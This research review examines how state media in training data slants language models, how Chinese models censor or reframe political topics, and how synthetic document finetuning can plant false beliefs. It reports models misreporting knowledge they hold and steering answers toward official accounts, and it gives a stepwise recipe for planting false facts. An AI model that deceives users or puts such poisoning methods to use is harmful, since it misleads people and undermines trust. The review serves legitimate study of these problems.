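The effect was strongest when the questions were in Simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles. It also appeared in Traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share progressively fewer written symbols with Simplified Chinese. English answers also shifted, but less, and answers about other countries changed much less. The researchers found the same pattern in a later model, Llama 3.1 8B. The effect shrank when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, which suggests that later training can reduce a slant learned in pretraining.

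The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but the paper cautions that it gives little idea of how much such news has shifted the answers of ChatGPT or Claude. A model is influenced most by the text it has seen most recently, and in the experiment the state media came last, just before light post-training. In a commercial model's training data, the same text would be scattered through a far larger collection.

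### The same question in two languages

The experiment suggests a prediction about commercial models. If Chinese state media mostly affects answers in Chinese, a model trained on it should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English.

The fourth study tested this prediction, which Waight and colleagues had registered in advance. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine research assistants, who did not know the original language of each answer, chose the more favourable one. They chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions about other countries, where guessing would give about 50%. The language of a question can still affect the tone of an answer about other countries, but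 not consistently in one direction. Most raters chose the Chinese answer as more favourable on some of these questions and the English answer on others.

The researchers then used language models as judges so they could test more models, on 828 questions about six countries. On questions about China, the judges chose the Chinese-language answer as more favorable to the country 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o. Greater capability evidently did not protect these models from the slant in their training text, and larger models may absorb more of it. For several models, the Chinese answers were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea. Correcting the results with human labels barely changed them.

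The fifth study used questions from real users, because questions written by researchers can be artificial. It took 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between ordinary users and OpenAI's models, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model tested again answered more favourably in Chinese.

The researchers estimate that only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concern Chinese politics. About half of those ask the model to write something, often a school essay or a document for work, and only about 30% ask for information or an opinion. A slanted answer may therefore also reach people who never used the chatbot but read what it wrote.

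These two studies can't separate state influence from other differences between Chinese and English text. The web-page copy in the Llama experiment suggests that ordinary Chinese writing accounts for part of the gap. But ordinary writing on the Chinese web is also censored, so it doesn't show what Chinese authors would publish freely.

### Thirty-seven countries

If control of the press causes the gap, the gap should be larger in countries where the press is less free. The sixth study looked at 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Sweden, where at least 70% of the main language's speakers live in the country. A single government has a good chance of shaping much of the text available in such a language. English, Spanish and Arabic would not suit this comparison, because many governments and independent publishers produce text in each.

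Waight and colleagues asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the difference in how favourable the answers were with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. In countries with less press freedom, the answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to those in power. In the freest countries, the answers in the two languages differed little, or those in the national language were slightly harsher.

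This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from free ones in many other ways. Two checks make the result more convincing. The pattern survived when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, with one exception, Claude Sonnet compared with Chinese. It also mostly disappeared when they asked about the United States or China in the same national languages. So Turkmen, for example, does not seem to make a model more polite about governments in general. (There was some extra warmth towards China in the languages of less free countries.)

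Official text that isn't propaganda can also have this kind of effect. In a small additional study of national vaccination schedules, the researchers found signs that public health agencies can influence models in the same way. This presumably helps parents who ask about vaccines in the national language.

### Newer models

The main tests used models from 2023 and 2024, which the companies have essentially retired, according to the researchers' companion article in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, so the researchers repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on models that were current when it appeared in 2026. They report that the findings held.

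The new tests for the 37 countries covered models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4. According to the project's *Cross-National Audit*, a panel of six models judged most of the answers, which reduces the risk that one judge's bias determines the result. The original study judged refusals like any other answer, but the new one drops a question if the model refused it in either language. This has little effect on GPT-5.5's results, since it refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so its results cover only the questions it answered in both languages.

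The project's *Memorization Evidence* reports that the newer models also complete more of the state phrases from memory. Part of the increase could come from changes in the method. The new models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much, and the scoring program now looks for a match anywhere in the reply. Larger models would also be expected to memorise more, regardless of the method.

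The studies treat a model's English answer as the neutral reference, so a model that favours China in both languages will show only a small gap between them. The project's *Cross-Model Audit* points out this weakness and names DeepSeek V4 Pro as an example. To avoid this problem, the researchers compared nine models directly with one another and placed every combination of model and language on a single scale for each country. The same problem could arise if a Western developer made its model translate every question into English before answering. The gap would vanish, but any slant that had already spread into the English answers would remain.

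The repeated studies do not include the retraining experiment, so the direct evidence that state media causes the slant still comes from two small Llama models.

### Which languages are most exposed

The Chinese-language web is enormous, which dilutes official text, but many languages have a much smaller web. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each language's training text comes from state media. They searched the FineWeb collections, large open sets of web text for pretraining, for pages from outlets listed in the State Media Monitor database. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million after removing duplicate pages.

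They count public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, as "state media", along with outlets that a government controls. The table gives both the total share and the share from government-controlled outlets.

| Language | Share of all pages that come from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
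| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The most striking figure is the 17.8% for Uyghur, but FineWeb has only 166,000 pages in Uyghur, so roughly 30,000 articles are enough to produce it. Of those articles, 58.5% come from outlets labelled as state-controlled. The rest come from outlets with no label for state control, and none come from outlets labelled independent. Norwegian Nynorsk has a similar share, but all of it comes from independent public broadcasting, so it is no cause for concern.

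The Chinese figure of 0.2% is lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, but the two teams searched different collections and counted different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, whereas the 1.64% includes official wording that other sites have copied. If only 12% of the matching documents come from government and news sites, those documents make up about 0.2% of the Chinese text, although the close agreement may be a coincidence. Li and colleagues' shares for the smaller languages probably miss copied text too.

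Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text online and few speakers abroad. Uyghur and Turkmen come close to this description. The study tested 37 languages, including Turkmen but not Uyghur.

State media makes up well under 1% of English pages, and its share has fallen since 2017. However, state-controlled outlets supplied 93% of the English state-media pages in 2025, up from 39% in 2013. Li and colleagues attribute the last steep rise, which began in late 2024, mainly to independent publishers that blocked web crawlers. Controlled outlets mostly continued to allow them. The exact percentages depend on how outlets are labeled. The database reclassified the US government's foreign broadcasters as controlled in 2025, and under the 2022 labels the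 rise is from 33% to 82%.

### State media as a source during answering

Many chatbots also search for documents while they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. State media can then affect an answer even if the model never saw it in training. Li and colleagues tested this by asking four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. They asked in English and in the claimants' languages, and varied the articles the models received.

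State media shifted the models' answers towards the claims of the country that published it. The effect was strongest when a model received articles from only one country, in English. Governments publish such articles mostly for foreign readers. In that case, two of the models' answers also differed sharply depending on the language of the question. The researchers suggest that the English articles may be more partisan, or that models may trust English text more readily, but their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

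When a model received articles from all the rival countries together, its answers became more consistent across languages but not more accurate. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with Wikipedia. State media lowered it in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2, while retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8. Part of Wikipedia's advantage comes from being both a source and the standard for marking the answers. The models are now old, and the researchers leave testing newer ones to later work.

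Retrieval can change a model's answer without changing its beliefs. A model that repeats a claim from a retrieved article may have no belief on the subject, or may even believe the opposite, so its error may not be sincere. Errors from retrieval are also easier to correct than errors from training, because a developer can change the list of sources without retraining the model.

### Slant and false belief

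Nobody is known to have trained ChatGPT or Claude to mislead people on behalf of the government of China or Turkmenistan. The researchers say in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence the models. If the slant came from the training text, the models are repeating what they learned, with no instruction to hide anything. Their slanted answers would then be the closest example in public use of a sincere error caused by a state.

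Some Western models also refuse political requests, but this seems more likely to come from caution learned in post-training than from state media. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. Ten models, most of them American, refused on average 34% of requests to criticise governments that restrict speech, compared with 14% for freer countries. Google's Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting the monarch when it declined to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, although the testers were in Australia.

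The six studies measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were true, so it is harder to say whether the slanted answers are sincere errors. Suppose two models describe the dam failure. One dwells on the soldiers who dug survivors out of the mud, and the other dwells on the engineer whose warnings officials ignored. Both give the death toll as 400. A judge would call the first answer more favourable to the government, yet neither contains a false statement. Slant comes from what an answer selects and emphasises, so a model can be heavily slanted without holding any false beliefs.

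The judges in the studies chose which answer reflected more positively on a country or its leaders. They had no list of correct answers, and many of the questions, such as "What is your view on Xi Jinping?", don't have one. The percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable than another, not by how much, so a result of 88% could come from many small differences in tone.

Some questions are closer to matters of fact, such as whether a country's courts are corrupt. The retrained Llama model's claim that China is a democracy is also more than a change in tone, because it reversed the original answer. Even if the Party defines democracy differently, the claim will mislead most readers unless the answer makes clear whose definition it uses. But one reversed answer doesn't show that the model believes the claim. The researchers did not test this by arguing with the model or checking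 whether it relied on the claim in other tasks.

It is even harder to say what a commercial model believes when its answers differ between languages. Suppose a model gives the death toll as 40 in the country's own language and as 400 in English. It may believe 400 but have learned to give readers the figure their newspapers print, which would be misreporting even if no developer intended it. It may have learned a separate habit from each body of text and have no settled belief. Or it may believe 40 and give 400 in English only because English documents usually do.

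The Llama experiment shows that training text can shift answers even when the language of the question stays the same, so adapting to the reader cannot fully explain that result. For commercial models, all three possibilities remain open. Researchers could narrow them down by showing a model both of its answers and asking, in each language, which is right. The six studies only compared answers the models gave separately.

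## Do today's censored models know more than they say?

The slant that Waight and colleagues measured probably came from pretraining. Chinese chatbot developers, who have legal reasons to prevent certain answers, seem by contrast to do much of their censoring in post-training. By then the model has already learned about the censored events, so it may still contain information that it leaves out of its answers.

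Researchers can test whether a censored model has learned more than it usually says, because the withheld knowledge tends to appear in some of its answers. If a model gives the correct names and dates in one answer out of five, and nobody has supplied them, it must have learned them. But if it never gives them, it may not have learned them, or the researchers may not have found a way to bring them out.

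### Signs that post-training is responsible

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to models developed in China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often, wrote shorter answers and made more errors. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so weaker ability does not fully explain it. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language mattered less than the model's origin.

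American models questioned in Chinese did not behave much like Chinese models, which suggests that Chinese-language training text is not the whole cause. But Chinese developers may also choose different pretraining text, and Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not show that regulation caused the difference.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these difficulties by comparing how each model responded to the same political request set in China, in a foreign democracy or in a fictional place. Of the ten models tested, the Chinese-developed ones refused much more often when the setting was China. They were also more reluctant to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even if the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Ignorance cannot explain this pattern, since a model that will help plan a rally in a fictional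 country is able to help plan one in China.

Not every Chinese model refuses in this way. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared refusals on 32 sensitive questions about China with refusals on 32 matched questions about other countries, such as the Kent State shootings in place of Tiananmen. Of 38 models with usable results, only four had refusal rates that differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two sets. Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B both had a gap of 74 points, and one of the other two was Amazon's Nova, an American model. An earlier round with only eight questions gave Moonshot's Kimi K2 a gap of 88 points, which shrank to 9 with the full set.

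### Bringing out facts that a model withholds

The most direct evidence comes from Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They studied two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, which also handles images. They had an OpenAI model write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects: Covid, the Dalai Lama, Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward, Hong Kong, Liu Xiaobo, Taiwan, Tiananmen, Tibet, the Uyghurs, Xi Jinping and Xinjiang. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions it answered least accurately, used ten to tune their methods and tested them on the other 90.

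The researchers also needed a list of facts that a good answer would contain. To build it, they had GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that discusses these subjects freely, answer each question 20 times. They split the answers into single claims and kept those that appeared at least three times and that a Google model judged correct. This produced more than 1,500 reference facts. One is that the police detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008 over Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms that he had helped to write.

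Without any intervention, Qwen3-32B contradicted at least one reference fact in 36.6% of its answers, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 45.4%. But both models also gave correct information. Across ten answers to each question, Qwen3-32B stated 68.8% of the facts more often than it contradicted them, so it had evidently learned much of what its other answers denied or left out.

Casademunt and colleagues then gave both models honesty training on conversations unrelated to the sensitive subjects. In each conversation, an assistant answers a question, sometimes deceptively because its instructions require it, and the user asks whether the answer was fully honest and unbiased. The model learns from a truthful reply to this follow-up question. In one dataset, for example, the assistant plays down the symptoms of failing brakes, as instructed, and later admits it.

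| | Qwen3-32B, before | Qwen3-32B, after | Qwen3-VL-8B, before | Qwen3-VL-8B, after | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and completeness (0–100) | 42.8 | 52.0 | 17.2 | 40.2 | 94.0 |
| Reference facts stated per answer | 44.9% | 55.4% | 14.1% | 52.3% | 82.0% |
| Answers contradicting a reference fact | 36.6% | 32.9% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 3.9% |

The score in the top row measures truthfulness, although the researchers call it an "honesty score". The improvement was much larger for Qwen3-VL-8B. The share of facts that it stated correctly in most of its ten answers rose from 26% to 73%. The training conversations did not contain these facts, so the model must already have stored them.

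It is less clear that the honesty training caused the improvement. Training on ordinary chat examples from Alpaca, a standard dataset, also made the answers more accurate, though by less. The benefit disappeared when the researchers kept the Alpaca questions but had a DeepSeek model write the replies. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that any further training gradually removes the censorship. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original Alpaca replies may have moved the models towards "non-Chinese values".

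A model that has learned from both the foreign press and the *People's Daily* can presumably imitate either. If so, some of the honesty training may have changed which account the model repeats without revealing which one it believes. But the honesty data that worked best came from Qwen3-32B itself, so imitation of a Western assistant is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### Recognising false answers

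A model that believes a fact should also use it in other tasks, such as checking someone else's work. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen model its own earlier answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of the untruthful answers and only 8.3% of the truthful ones. Its success rates on the two kinds of answer averaged 86.3%, compared with 83.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 91.8% for GPT-4.1 mini and 50% for guessing.

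The results were worse when the researchers asked each model directly whether its last response had been inaccurate or biased. Qwen3-32B fell to 75.3%. Qwen3-VL-8B did worse than chance, flagging 20.5% of its untruthful answers and 51.6% of its truthful ones. Yet it judged the same kind of answer well when it seemed to come from another model. Qwen3-VL-8B had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it to its own statements, as one would expect from a model that misreports.

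This is the best evidence that the models believe the true account and don't just recite it occasionally. But the researchers excluded answers that scored well on one measure and badly on another, which made the task easier. Many of the untruthful answers also contain official slogans, so a model might flag some of them by their style alone.

They also looked for signs of the truth inside the models with a probe, a simple program that learns to classify a model's internal activity. They trained it on true statements that followed an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate. The probe separated truthful from untruthful answers with an average success rate of 71.3% for Qwen3-32B and 82.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. But in a separate check on the ten tuning questions, it ranked the answers only slightly better than chance, so this evidence is weaker.

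### Larger models and the remaining errors

Casademunt and colleagues also tested several ways of getting around a model's restrictions, some by changing the input and others by changing the model. Two of the most effective methods also worked on three far larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. DeepSeek's accuracy score rose from 15.3 to 82.6 with one method and to 76.9 with the other. Qwen3.5's rose from 27.1 to 75.6 and 50.5, respectively. So the larger models store the facts too. The researchers did not retrain models of that size, so it is unknown whether honesty training would make them state those facts.

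No method eliminated the false answers. Even with the most successful one, Qwen3-32B still contradicted a reference fact in 16.9% of its answers, about four times the rate for GPT-4.1 mini. Some of these errors may be remaining censorship, and others may be sincere errors, which honesty training could not correct.

A few answers may also have been marked incorrectly. One reference fact is that, after police used force in a Hong Kong metro station, the lack of a transparent investigation "further entrenched public suspicion". That is more an interpretation than a fact, so an answer could contradict it without being plainly false.

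### Suppressing the censorship inside a model

Frank looked inside nine downloadable models from five developers to see whether they recognise politically sensitive questions. A probe separated the sensitive questions from ordinary ones perfectly, but it did equally well when the labels were random, so the perfect score was not evidence of recognition. When Frank tested the probe on subjects left out of its training, it still scored between 94% and 100% on eight models. One of these was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, so recognising a sensitive subject evidently does not require Chinese post-training. It does not require much knowledge either, since a model can classify a question about Tiananmen as political without knowing what happened there.

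In the more informative experiment, Frank altered four of the models to suppress their censoring behaviour. Three of them, GLM-4-9B, a small DeepSeek model and Phi-4-mini, then gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers, and none substituted a different historical event. Frank concludes that post-training had left their knowledge intact and changed only how they used it.

The numbers support this less strongly than the conclusion suggests. Across the three models, 15 of 32 answers were already accurate before the change, and 17 were accurate after it. Partly accurate answers rose from five to seven, and evasive ones fell from six to four. These totals include Phi-4-mini, an American model that served as a control.

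Frank gives a cleaner example, the Chinese model GLM-Z1, which needed no alteration. In English, it gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship, though its English answers show that it had stored the facts.

The fourth altered model, Qwen3-8B, behaved very differently. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's short-lived invitation to criticise the Party. Of 96 answers, 39% were about the wrong event, 20% gave a wrong date, 19% were garbled and 1% were accurate.

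The intervention seems more likely to have damaged Qwen3-8B's answers than to have revealed that the model never learned about these events. Pearl Harbor is neither the official account of 1989 nor a sensible guess by a model that doesn't know what happened. The garbled answers also suggest that the intervention disrupted more than censorship, and Frank notes that the strongest settings made the text less coherent. A different intervention on the same model produced no wrong events, and 13% of the answers were partly correct. Frank thinks that in this model the signal for a sensitive subject overlaps with knowledge of the subject, so removing one also removes the other.

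The results from Qwen3-VL-8B support the same conclusion, since it is similar in size to Qwen3-8B, belongs to the same family, and stored most of the reference facts. But neither of Frank's interventions produced more than 1% fully accurate answers from Qwen3-8B, so it remains unproven that this model stored the facts too. To settle the question, researchers would have to find the facts in the unaltered model, perhaps by giving it tasks that depend on them.

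### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so auditors can check whether the two agree. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects taken from articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. DeepSeek's service blocked 12 of them, returning an error message or an empty reply. For another 72 subjects, about 11%, the reasoning used at least one key word from the question but the final answer used none. Neither problem occurred with 20 subjects chosen as uncontroversial.

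In these cases, the subject appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. That is good evidence of suppression but weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because the key words came from the question. Reasoning can repeat the name of a protest without including any facts about it.

Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, to see what answer that reasoning would normally lead to. R1's comments on specific events used words such as "oversight", "media" and "data" less often than V3's answers did.

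On historical subjects, by contrast, R1's answers stayed close to those V3 produced from the same reasoning, even though R1 censored about a quarter of these subjects. Qiu and colleagues infer that the reasoning had drifted from the question because of a filter in the underlying model, a bias in its training data, or both. If training data are the cause, some of R1's false answers about history may be sincere.

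Researchers cannot compare a model's reasoning with its answer when the model skips the reasoning. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three other models did not flag as unsafe. In the censored replies, R1's reasoning was blank. Open refusals made up 2.7% of these replies, and the other 97.3% were stock statements favourable to China. For example, when asked about the history behind Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times.

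R1 gives these replies even when people download it and run it on their own computers, so a filter on DeepSeek's website cannot be the only cause. The blank reasoning and formulaic wording suggest that the model learned to give them in post-training, but do not show whether it has also stored a different account.

A model's visible reasoning may be a poor guide to how it arrives at its answers. The China Media Project reported in February 2026 that Qwen3's reasoning about China listed instructions to be positive and avoid criticism. But the researchers had used a leading sentence to elicit the list, and the model may have invented instructions to fit it. Similar prompts about the United States, Kenya and Belgium produced instructions to stay neutral, so the model seems to treat China differently, whether or not the list reflects how it was trained.

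### From refusals to steered answers

A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. Frank tested Qwen models on 16 sensitive questions in Chinese and found that the newest ones were more likely to answer, but in the government's terms. Qwen2.5-7B, released in September 2024, refused one question, and Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused four. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none. An AI judge rated the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (government talking points), and the average rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to 5.

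Sixteen questions is a small sample, and refusals rose before they fell. The judge may also have been too strict. In another of Frank's tests, the judge classified 43 answers as evasive in the Party's favour, but a human reader agreed on only 14.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar trend in models that interpret images as well as text. It tested four generations of Qwen, with 2,412 answers from each.

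| Model | Refusals | Answers that advanced the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The steered answers usually replaced a sensitive subject with a harmless one. Models in the study described tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade and a detention facility as a vocational training centre. In a sample, the AI judge missed more than half of the steered answers that human experts identified, so the real rates are probably higher. But the newer models differ from the older ones in size or design, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether a change in post-training caused the trend. More state media in the pretraining text could have contributed.

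This change makes misreporting harder to distinguish from sincere error. A refusal makes no claim, but a model that calls the tanks a parade may have learned what really happened or only the false account. Auditors who count only refusals would record the newer models as an improvement.

### Facts that the tests could not reach

The strongest evidence that censored models know the truth concerns famous events. Casademunt and colleagues used a model to write their questions and told it to choose the most iconic and widely recognised aspects of each subject. In selecting questions, they scored a refusal as 50 out of 100 and a false answer as close to 0, which favoured questions that Qwen3-32B answered falsely over those it refused. They also report preferring questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers over questions that the model always refused.

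This choice suited a comparison of ways to bring out hidden knowledge, since a question about something the model never learned would be no use for that. But it also means the success rates cannot be applied to censored subjects in general. The scoring did not strictly require a correct answer, so the questions may include a few about things the model never learned. After honesty training, Qwen3-VL-8B still contradicted 20.2% of the reference facts more often than it stated them and never mentioned another 6.6%, but nobody knows how many of those facts it had learned.

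Foreign newspapers, archives and encyclopedias have described Tiananmen and Xinjiang at length, and whatever filtering Alibaba applied to its pretraining text left in many of the facts. Qwen3.5-397B still contained them when it appeared in February 2026, three months after China's data standards took effect, although Alibaba may have collected the text before then. Far less information would remain in the training data about a local disaster that only the domestic press covered.

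The list of reference facts has the same limitation, because it contains only what GPT-4.1 mini could state. If the true death toll from the dam never reached the web, GPT-4.1 mini would also have learned the official figure of 40. That would then be the reference answer, and a Qwen model that gave it would receive full marks.

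## Can training text make a model believe a falsehood?

A model that has read only the official figure of 40 deaths will presumably give that figure when asked. It is harder to tell whether the model believes the figure or has only learned to recite it. Researchers have studied this problem by training models on documents that treat a false claim as true, then checking how widely the claim affects the model's behaviour.

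### What would count as belief

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it reliably predicts what it does. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed, for example, will take another route and warn a friend. If a model believes that 40 people died when the dam failed, that belief should help predict its estimate of how many coffins the town needed and how it would correct a pupil's essay about the disaster. If the model gives the figure only when asked for the death toll, there is little reason to say that it believes it.

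Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that behaviour alone is a weaker guide to a model's beliefs than to a person's. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but this doesn't work on a model because it can't collect winnings. Researchers can, however, read every number inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal pattern that marks statements as true or false, and they set four requirements that such a pattern can meet to varying degrees.

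- Accuracy: on subjects the model should know about, the pattern marks mostly true statements as true.
- Coherence: the marks agree with one another. If "40 people died" counts as true, "the death toll was not 40" should count as false.
- Uniformity: the same pattern works for different subjects, such as geography and baking.
- Use: the model relies on the pattern when it writes, so altering the pattern changes the text.

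Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has found what a model believes, and neither does coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that could tell true statements from false ones more than 80% of the time. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. A coherent pattern can also mislead, because it might track what most Westerners believe or, in a model trained on a controlled press, what the newspapers print.

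The accuracy requirement may seem to exclude a model with false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence. They point out that whoever controls the training data can act as Descartes' demon, an imagined spirit that feeds a mind only illusions. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and helps explain why models perform well, but they say reasonableness might be a better standard for models trained on specially curated text.

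The two standards need not conflict, since Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on suitable subjects. A model trained on a controlled press will still have learned that Paris is in France. Researchers could use such facts to find the pattern for truth, then apply it to statements about the dam. This would work only if the pattern were the same across statements, and the evidence on that is mixed. One team found that it differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

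### A model that imitates many speakers

During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by astronomers and astrologers, and by party newspapers and the exiles who oppose them. It has to reproduce all their opinions, so it may seem odd to ask which ones it believes. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has raised a related objection, that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences.

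Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with how a model reaches it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and in the process they came to track the truth about many things. Tracking the truth may likewise help a model predict text.

That is a better answer to Shanahan than to the point about many speakers, because a model could track what is true and what each speaker would say without having any view of its own. This objection is hard to answer for a model that has only been pretrained.

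But people mostly talk to assistants, and post-training gives an assistant one default character. Researchers can test whether that character has a stable view by setting it a different task, arguing with it, or telling it to stop playing a role. If the answer stays the same throughout, it seems fair to call it the assistant's belief. The model was probably imitating someone if the answer disappears when the prompt changes.

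### How to plant a false fact

The most thorough tests of this kind come from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished assistant from Meta, and used a method called synthetic document finetuning. One false fact was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C). They planted it in four steps.

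1. They started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It included background, supporting reasons and consequences. The cake version also recommended frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
2. A language model listed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It came up with specific documents of each kind, wrote them, then criticised and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, at a cost of roughly $80 per fact.
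3. The researchers put a fixed tag at the start of each document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the planted fact in unrelated conversations.
4. They trained the assistant to predict all this text, just as in pretraining. At no point did they reward it for answering a question with "450°F".

They repeated the procedure for 24 false facts, usually planting one at a time, and sorted the facts into four grades of plausibility.

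| Grade | Facts | Example | What the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after its knowledge ends | 5 | The uprising against Syria's Assad regime in December 2024 failed | Nothing that contradicts the claim |
| Recent events | 5 | In August 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution | True reports of the event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim on inspection |
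| Egregious | 9 | Cakes bake at 450°F; Western intelligence agencies faked the Berlin Wall | Basic knowledge that many sources repeat |

The cake claim belongs to the least plausible grade, so it is one of the harder cases.

For comparison, the researchers tried two other methods. First, they put the false fact in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and used the most effective of 20 persuasive versions. Second, they edited the model's internal numbers that seemed to link a subject to a fact, for example to change the fact from 350 to 450. The editing worked poorly, often changing one detail and leaving the rest of the story unchanged.

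### Using the falsehood

A model that believed the cake claim would apply it even when nobody had asked about cake temperatures. Slocum and colleagues tested this in three ways. They gave the model practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They asked about consequences, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs. They also asked for rough estimates that depend on the claim through several steps. For instance, a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted the real world or one in which the false claim was true, and the researchers set aside answers that fitted both.

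Models trained on the documents often used the false facts, though less often in practical tasks when the fact was egregiously false. A false fact could also affect a model's answers to distantly related questions. For example, a model that had learned a false law of gravity changed its estimate of the chances of finding planets around other stars.

The documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers just as often when the researchers asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. The slant that Waight and colleagues trained into a smaller Llama model was weaker in languages other than that of the training text. A specific claim may carry over between languages more easily than a general tone, but the two experiments differed in too many ways for a firm comparison.

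Models that were only given the false fact in a prompt also did well on these tests. A model can follow instructions to design an oven for baking cakes at 450°F without believing that cakes should be baked at that temperature, so using a claim is not enough to show that a model believes it.

### Defending the falsehood

The two groups responded differently when the researchers challenged them. In one test, the researchers warned the model in its instructions, "You were just finetuned on something false", and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a passage that contained the claim. In a third, Claude argued against the claim over several turns of conversation.

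The Kansas vote shows the difference between the prompted and trained models. 59% of voters rejected the amendment, but in the planted story it passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the prompted model answered that voters had rejected it, while the trained model answered that "according to verified information" it had passed. When asked to find the error in a passage, the trained model overlooked the result and instead disputed whether the courts had blocked the abortion ban that followed. In the debate, it defended the false result by citing high rural turnout, a detail from the planted story.

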